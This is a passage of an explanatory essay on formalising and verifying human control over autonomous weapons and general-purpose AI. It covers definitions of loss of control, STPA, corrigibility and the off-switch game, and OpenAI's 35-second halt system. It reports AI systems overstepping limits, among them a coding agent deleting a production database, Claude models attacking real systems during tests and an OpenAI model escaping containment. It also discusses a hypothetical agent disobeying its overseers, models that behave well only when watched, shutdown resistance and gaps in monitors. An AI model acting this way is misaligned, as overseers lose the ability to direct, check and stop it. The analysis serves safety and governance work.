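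Deciding whose reasons count is even harder. If the operator panics and vetoes a shot at a real missile, the gun responds to the operator's reasons but not the captain's. A formula can give one person priority over another, but it cannot show that this choice is right.

Tracing looks simpler to formalise:

always (the gun fires → for some person p: p is linked to the firing AND p understands the gun AND p knows they are responsible)

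Verifying the first part requires keeping records. An examiner can partly test the second by asking the operator what the gun would do in various situations. For the third, a signature is evidence that somebody told p about the responsibility. But the formula would also be true if the navy named a well-trained junior operator who had no power to change the 4-second limit. Blaming that operator for the airliner would be unfair, and fairness is a major purpose of tracing. Adding a fourth condition, that p could have prevented the outcome, would help by pointing to the designers or the captain in the airliner case.

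| Definition | Verdict on the gun |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous; permitted if the level of human judgment is "appropriate" |
| December 2025 UN draft | A lethal autonomous weapon; can comply through limits on targets, area, time and number of engagements |
| ICRC | Acceptable if it targets only missiles and identifies them reliably |
| Tracking | Fails if it would fire at an airliner |
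| Tracing | Depends on whether someone with real influence understood the gun and accepted responsibility |

### What an inspector could confirm

An inspector could confirm from the design documents and software that the veto blocks firing, that the gun waits the full 4 seconds, and that it cannot change its own limits on area and targets. These are ordinary properties of a small program, so engineers might be able to prove them. Showing that the 4-second wait is shorter than the operator's 6-second reaction time requires only the design documents and a measurement of that reaction time.

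Logs could show who was on duty, when each alert appeared, and whether the gun fired or the operator pressed the button, but they would show little about the operator's judgment. If the operator never used the veto, the gun may have been right every time, or the operator may have stopped paying attention. The inspector could learn more from a log that also recorded what was on the screen and whether the operator opened the details of each object. States could have cited the word "traceability" in the Geneva report when asking each other to keep such logs, but the word was removed.

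Trials are the best way to test whether operators can use the veto well. The inspector could mix simulated airliners into an exercise and count how many the operators vetoed in time. If they vetoed all 300 in time, the inspector could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 1% under the same conditions. Operators are likely to be more alert when they know an inspector is watching than at the end of a quiet night shift, so the trials should include quiet nights.

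None of this evidence would show that a 1% miss rate is acceptable or that the level of human judgment is "appropriate". The inspector could only report the figures to someone with the authority to decide.

### Two ways to share a steering wheel

A driver supervising a Level 2 car has a similar job to the gun's operator, because the car carries on unless the driver intervenes. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested whether drivers' behaviour reveals how much control they feel they have. They started from four properties that earlier researchers had derived from tracking and tracing.

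| Property | What drivers rated after each drive |
|---|---|
| The system has a defined domain, including moral limits, and stays within it | Nothing, because it was the same throughout |
| Person and system have compatible pictures of each other and the situation | Whether the car understood them, whether they understood it, and whether they worked together |
| The person has enough ability and authority to control the outcome | Whether they had sufficient control |
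| Actions link to a person who is aware of their responsibility | Whether they felt responsible |

Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, all from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, drove in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car kept to 50 km/h on a two-way rural road, and the participants controlled only the steering. They had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles.

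The experiment compared haptic shared control, in which driver and automation push on the wheel together, with traded control. In traded control, the automation steers until the driver pushes hard enough, then gives way completely and resumes after the driver has relaxed for more than a second. Each participant drove once manually and four times in each mode. In every automated drive, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning. The researchers had told participants that the automation might make such mistakes.

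Drivers responded sooner under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. They also used less peak force, intervened more often and kept a slightly longer time to collision. The differences in response time and number of interventions call for some caution because the researchers measured both differently in the two modes. Time to collision does not have this problem, but its difference was smaller, at about a third of a standard deviation.

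The links between behaviour and feelings were much weaker. George and colleagues predicted 15 such links and confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. This result held after correcting for testing 15 predictions.

Contrary to the prediction, drivers who responded more slowly to the failure tended to report more control. Complacency might explain this, but drivers with shared control both responded faster and reported more control, which doesn't fit. George and colleagues suggest that a late response requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. The link between slower responses and reported control would not remain significant after the same statistical correction, so it may be a coincidence.

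George and colleagues present the experiment as a trial of their method, not a general finding about drivers, which is sensible with such a small group of similar people. The experiment also gives a good reason not to certify control by asking people whether they feel in control. The automation followed a pre-recorded path and could not understand anybody, yet drivers felt more understood when it resisted them less. A manufacturer could raise the ratings by making the steering resist less, without making the car respond to any more of the driver's reasons. The time left before a collision is closer to what a certifier needs to measure.

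The drivers' written comments are useful for design. Drivers felt more in control when they could easily override the car, and less when it pushed against them. One felt less responsible after the car seemed to force a manoeuvre. This could be a problem for tracing if that driver would still be legally liable for a crash.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think armed forces should aim for "meaningful human command". They argue that "control" implies machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. Many Western armed forces instead say they follow "mission command", in which a commander sets out the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues expect the human role to move from control towards command as machines become more capable.

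This objection is somewhat persuasive against requiring a person to approve every shot. It is less persuasive against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, which do not require constant supervision, or against the December draft, whose limits on targets, area and time resemble a commander's orders.

Command may also be harder to verify. An order to "protect the convoy with acceptable risk" is not a property that can be verified until somebody defines the risk, whereas "do not fire outside this area" already is. Human subordinates fill such gaps using training and experience they share with their commander, and they answer for the result. Hepworth and colleagues rate machines "yes and no" on several principles of mission command. The December draft places legal obligations on people and states, never on machines, so a commander who delegates to a machine still needs evidence of how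 it will interpret the order.

Other critics object that "meaningful human control" lets states appear to agree when they do not. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records a reply from Article 36, which regards the phrase as shorthand that needs specific obligations to give it substance, and argued that the Geneva draft was supplying them. This was a good answer while the draft was gaining detail. It became less convincing in September, when states kept the general commitment to human control but cut several terms that an inspector could have used.

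### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that nobody would use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026).

An assurance about autonomous weapons would have needed a definition of autonomy. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon would not be autonomous if Claude proposed targets and an officer approved each one, but it would be if it fired unless the officer objected within 4 seconds. Claude might produce the same text in both cases, so to tell them apart, Anthropic would need to know what the military had connected Claude to.

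On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. A supplier needs some continuing access to check how a military customer uses its model, and this ruling gives the customer a legal argument for treating certain kinds of access as a threat.

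## Loss of control over general-purpose AI

An inspector can list what the operator of a ship's gun must be able to stop, because the gun has only one function. This is harder for a general-purpose AI model, which can do thousands of tasks, and many researchers worry that people could lose control of such models altogether. Some laws and company policies now require developers to assess this risk, but they define "loss of control" differently. Some events that have already happened count as loss of control under some of the main definitions but not under others.

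### The official definitions

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries, describes scenarios in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

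Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrate the difference with a coding agent that wiped a production database after people had told it not to change anything. The incident arguably counts as loss of control under the Code, because the agent's users could not reliably direct it. It does not count under the Report, because regaining control was simple.

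The Code's wording is also ambiguous, because it could mean either of these:

any one ability lost: NOT direct OR NOT modify OR NOT shut down

all three abilities lost: NOT direct AND NOT modify AND NOT shut down

Stix and colleagues assume that losing one of the three abilities is enough to count as loss of control. If people had to lose all three, the case of the database agent would not count, because its developer could still retrain it or switch it off. The Code's definition also sets no threshold for "reliably", so it doesn't settle whether a model meets that standard if it receives a million instructions a day and fails to follow a thousand of them.

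The Report's definition is harder to meet, but "no clear path" is also vague. Stix and colleagues note that the phrase leaves open whether control is lost when people could regain it only with great difficulty and at great cost.

Other official wording varies even more. A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, counts any of seven kinds of behaviour as loss of control. One is behaving contrary to an operator's instructions, which, read literally, includes a customer-service chatbot using a word its operator had banned. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risks named in both EU and Californian law. It applies mainly to models the company has released, and sometimes to models used only internally, where the risk comes from getting around oversight.

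*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) says that control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Neither the Code's definition nor the Report's mentions prediction, so newer work has not settled the definition.

### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found no common definition of "loss of control". Other industries did not provide one either. In the nuclear industry, for example, the term can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. Stix and colleagues therefore proposed degrees of loss of control, based on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

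| Degree | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction |

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. Of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios found in the literature, only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate, and four of those 12 end in human extinction.

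Degrees of loss of control let a regulator respond differently to a wiped database and a collapsed power grid. However, Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot separate the two. A one-hour outage that cost $2 billion would score higher on persistence than a nearly harmless program that nobody could ever delete. They acknowledge that cost may not be the best measure and do not intend the boundaries to be exact. A certifier would need to measure persistence separately, perhaps as the time between the decision to intervene and the end of the harm.

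### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never says what control is before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. For a goal g, this is roughly:

P(g, if you act) ≥ r AND P(g, if you do nothing) < r

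Here r is the probability that counts as reliable. People don't control whether they win a fair lottery, because the first probability is too low, or whether the sun rises, because the second is too high. An office manager with a good thermostat and heating system does control whether the office stays between 18 and 22 °C.

Chin and colleagues list four things that control requires, and give examples of how AI can undermine each.

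| Requirement | Meaning | How AI can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | Choosing attainable goals and changing them when necessary | A company overestimates its AI and sets goals it cannot reach |
| A control loop | Repeatedly sensing, deciding and acting | Biased facial recognition misinforms the police |
| Requisite variety | Enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way | AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court |
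| Goal alignment | Sub-goals that serve the main goal and don't conflict | An airline's chatbot offers discounts against company policy |

"Requisite variety" comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Suppose a court can examine 100 pieces of evidence a week and starts receiving 300. It could then no longer reliably reject fakes, even though no AI had taken control of the court or disobeyed anyone. The EU Code's definition would not cover this case, because people could still direct, modify and shut down every model involved.

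Under this definition, people can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. A delivery company whose route-planning software fails may lose control of that day's deliveries without losing control of its business. Any claim about control therefore has to specify who has it and over what.

The definition's main weakness is that r and the goals are up to whoever sets them. An organisation could stay "in control" by lowering its goals until it met them. Chin and colleagues count giving up after one failure as losing control, but they offer no test to distinguish giving up from sensibly changing a goal. An auditor could partly solve this by recording the goals in advance.

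### Control as staying within safety limits

Safety engineers have long used a narrower idea. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, a system is under control while it stays within set safety limits. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to an imaginary AI agent that reads suspects' messages for an intelligence agency and flags planned bombings. The analysis has four steps:

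1. **Identify losses and hazards.** The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. The hazard, a state that could lead to this loss, is a bomb threat that nobody has identified.
2. **Model the control structure.** Human overseers control the agent by updating it or changing which terms it looks for. They learn how it is doing by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations, and from other reports of threats.
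3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The overseers might fail to withdraw a bad agent, withdraw it too late, put it back into service too soon, or make an unnecessary update that causes new errors.
4. **Explain how these could happen.** The overseers might miscalculate the agent's error rate, or depend on the agent so much that they tolerate its mistakes. The agent might also predict which conversations they will sample and behave well only in those.

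Simple arithmetic can show that a control structure is weak even when the agent does not misbehave. Suppose the agent mistakenly ignores two bomb threats a day and overseers check a random 1% of unflagged conversations. The chance that they see at least one of the threats on a given day is 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%, so on average they would find their first missed threat after about 50 days.

STPA can supply properties that engineers try to verify, such as "always (overseers find a missed threat → eventually within 1 day they correct or withdraw the agent)". It does not prove that a system is safe, and Barrett and colleagues warn that no such method is guaranteed to find every hazard.

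STPA and the EU Code differ on one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios. The overseers order the agent to flag every conversation containing a certain word. The agent works out that this would overwhelm the analysts with false alarms, and ignores the order. If it still catches the real threats, the system stays within its safety limits, so under STPA control has not yet been lost. Under the Code it has, because the overseers can no longer reliably direct the agent. The Code's classification seems better here, because the overseers cannot tell an agent that disobeys for good reasons from one that is wrong.

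### Models that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic added a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

All four happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models.

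| Model | What it did | What it made of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated, despite clear evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
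| An internal research model | Entered outsiders' accounts | Concluded that the internet was a replica, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

Anthropic found that the models had acted recklessly and were biased towards interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign that they had pursued goals beyond the task, coordinated with one another or tried to evade oversight.

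| Definition | Was control lost? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Arguably | Anthropic could not rely on the models to leave real systems alone |
| International AI Safety Report | No | Stopping the test was a clear path back |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, over the tests; no, over the company or humanity | Anthropic failed to achieve the goal of a contained test |
| STPA | Yes | The tests broke the limit "affect only practice systems" |
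| Stix and colleagues | Probably a deviation | The harm was contained and apparently far below $1.4 billion |

The answer under the Code depends on the model. Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When Opus 4.7 saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, which suggests that clearer instructions would have directed it. Mythos 5's behaviour changed little as the evidence that the internet was real became clearer, and it stood down only when that evidence was unambiguous. "Reliably direct" therefore fits Mythos 5 less well than Opus 4.7. Rerunning incidents with altered evidence is one way to measure how reliably a model can be directed.

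STPA gives the clearest answer because it requires someone to write down the limit first. Here the limit is that whenever a model under test contacts a system, that system must belong to the test. This is a property of ordinary networks, so engineers could check it without knowing anything about the model's goals. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

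The same limit would not suit every test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Contact with outside systems was therefore allowed, but the model took actions that nobody had authorised. A specification for that test would have to define which actions were allowed.

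TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment in September, and that the kill switch failed when people tried to use it. The failed shutdown makes this incident fit the Code better than any of Anthropic's four. It still doesn't meet the Report's definition. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and later resumed it, so it had evidently regained control.

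### What obedience to shutdown means

Of the Code's three abilities, shutting a model down looks the easiest to formalise. In temporal logic, a first attempt is:

always (halt order → eventually within T (no action until restart))

Unlike the stopping property for the warehouse cart, this formula rules out a momentary halt. But a system could still satisfy it by hiding the button, talking its operator out of pressing it, or shutting down while a copy of itself runs elsewhere.

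Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to close these gaps in *Corrigibility*. They wanted a system that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, passes this behaviour on to any systems it builds, and otherwise does its normal job. They assumed that the system chooses the action with the highest expected score. Such a system usually scores nothing once it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. They examined ways of adjusting the score to remove this reason, but could not show that any of them met all the requirements.

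*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, asks when a machine would want to leave its off-switch alone. The machine is unsure whether its plan is good for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose it thinks that the plan has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −20:

act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

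switch off: 0

wait, if the person always decides correctly: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is best because the person blocks the plan exactly when it is bad. This assumes that the machine aims to satisfy the person's preferences, is uncertain what they are, and treats the person's decisions as reliable. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting if e is below 46%. But if the machine assigns a 95% probability to its plan being good, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it waits only if e is below about 10%. A machine that is overconfident about its plans may therefore override people who are right.

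Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property that also covers the person. In simplified form, it has three conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Obedience | The person asks for shutdown → the system shuts down |
| Vigilance | Carrying on would be worse than shutting down → the person asks for shutdown |
| Caution | Shutting down does not harm the person |

If all three are true, the person should not end up worse off for using the system. When carrying on is worse than stopping, they ask it to stop, it does, and stopping is harmless. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. As in the off-switch game, "worse" and "harm" refer to what the person can expect on average, so bad luck could still leave them worse off.

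Monitoring failed in Anthropic's incidents; the Opus 4.6 incident, for example, happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Nobody ordered the models to stop while they were attacking real systems, so the incidents did not test whether the models would obey, and a perfectly working halt button would have made no difference.

### The 35-second halt

OpenAI has since built a system that tracks jobs running on its research computers and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This is nearly a formal property:

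always (halt order for job j → eventually within 35 s (no output from j until restart))

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's number. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses. A cache, which temporarily stores earlier permissions, delays the refusal, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the default is to refuse all requests.

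Engineers could plausibly prove such a limit, because it depends on when cached permissions expire and not on what the model wants. But they would first need to specify several more things:

- **When the clock starts.** OpenAI counts from the decision to intervene, while 凤凰网 counts from the moment Control Room receives the order. If sending the order takes a minute, only the second version can be true.
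- **What has to stop.** Refusing further output does not stop a program that the model has already started on another machine. A complete halt would have to cover these programs too.
- **Which jobs it covers.** According to 凤凰网, the system covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is still adding other research jobs. Public services such as ChatGPT have separate arrangements.
- **Which routes exist.** The proof would assume that every request passes through the software that checks permissions. A copy of the model on an outside computer would break this assumption.
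- **How much can happen in the meantime.** A job running 1,000 copies of a model, each producing 50 words a second, could output 1.75 million words in 35 seconds.

The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to notice a problem, which also matters. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its three main incidents, the new ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that the internet was simulated also misled them. In STPA's terms, the sensor would have failed, so nobody would have sent the halt order.

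OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a wider set of defences, including isolated environments and close monitoring. This is sensible because a halt system is useful only when something else triggers it.

### Claims that nobody can test yet

It is harder to check that a model would not resist shutdown than to measure how quickly it halts. A test can show that the claim is false, but a model that passes may have recognised the test. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about what the newer models would do on the real internet.

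Uuk and colleagues found the same problem across the field. They rated 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". They mean that the evidence points towards a risk but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use, and a study that did might be impossible to run responsibly for the most dangerous abilities. Their evidence covers models only up to mid-2025. The 2026 incidents show how models behaved on real systems, but that behaviour was reckless, whereas Uuk and colleagues were looking for models that seek power.

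The Report's "no clear path to regaining control" also cannot be tested in advance. Testers can show that one path works, such as switching off a data centre, but to show that no path exists, they would have to rule out everything people might try.

A more basic problem with the UK government's latest proposal is that it leaves its terms undefined. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. As a formula, this is "always (humans control AI)", which nobody can check until somebody defines "humans", "control" and "AI". A company that could reliably shut down its own models might satisfy the formula even if no government or member of the public had any say in what the models did. Like "meaningful human control" of weapons, the phrase is easy to support because it leaves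 so much open.

A political call does not need to be as precise as a standard. Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would also cover incident disclosure and independent checks, which negotiators could fairly easily turn into verifiable properties. For example, they could require every developer to report unauthorised access to an outside system within three days of discovering it, and to let independent inspectors issue halt orders without warning.

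### Gradual loss

Some researchers think that precise definitions like these address the wrong problem. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), whose argument Chin and colleagues summarise, describe a gradual loss of control in which economies, cultures and states each come to depend less on people and drift away from what people want. This could happen without any model escaping or disobeying, and people could lose much of their influence even if every halt order still worked.

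Attempts to be precise about loss of control have left out some forms of it. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment from their study because it was too uncertain, and their method kept only scenarios whose cost they could estimate. Uuk and colleagues excluded "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them.

But a precise definition can also capture gradual loss of control if it covers more than the model. Suppose a payments company has 200 staff who could process all its payments by hand, and cuts 30% of the remaining staff each year after introducing an AI system. After five years it has 34, enough to process 17% of payments. The system still stops whenever anyone asks, so the obedience condition holds throughout. But shutting it down would now stop most of the payments, so Carey and Everitt's caution condition fails. The likely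 result, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, is that people see the need to switch a system off but are unwilling to because they depend on it.

The company could have noticed this early by testing another property: always (AI halted → eventually within 1 hour staff handle at least 80% of payments). A yearly drill would have failed after the first round of cuts. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend regular audits, and further checks whenever a system changes, because controls often weaken while nothing is going wrong.

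This answers the objection better for a single organisation than for a whole society. There is no agreed measure of how much influence people have over an economy or a culture, though Kulveit and colleagues propose developing estimates. Checking companies one at a time could also miss a shared weakness. Several payments companies might each pass their drills by planning to borrow staff from one another, but those plans would fail if they all had to switch off the same model on the same day.
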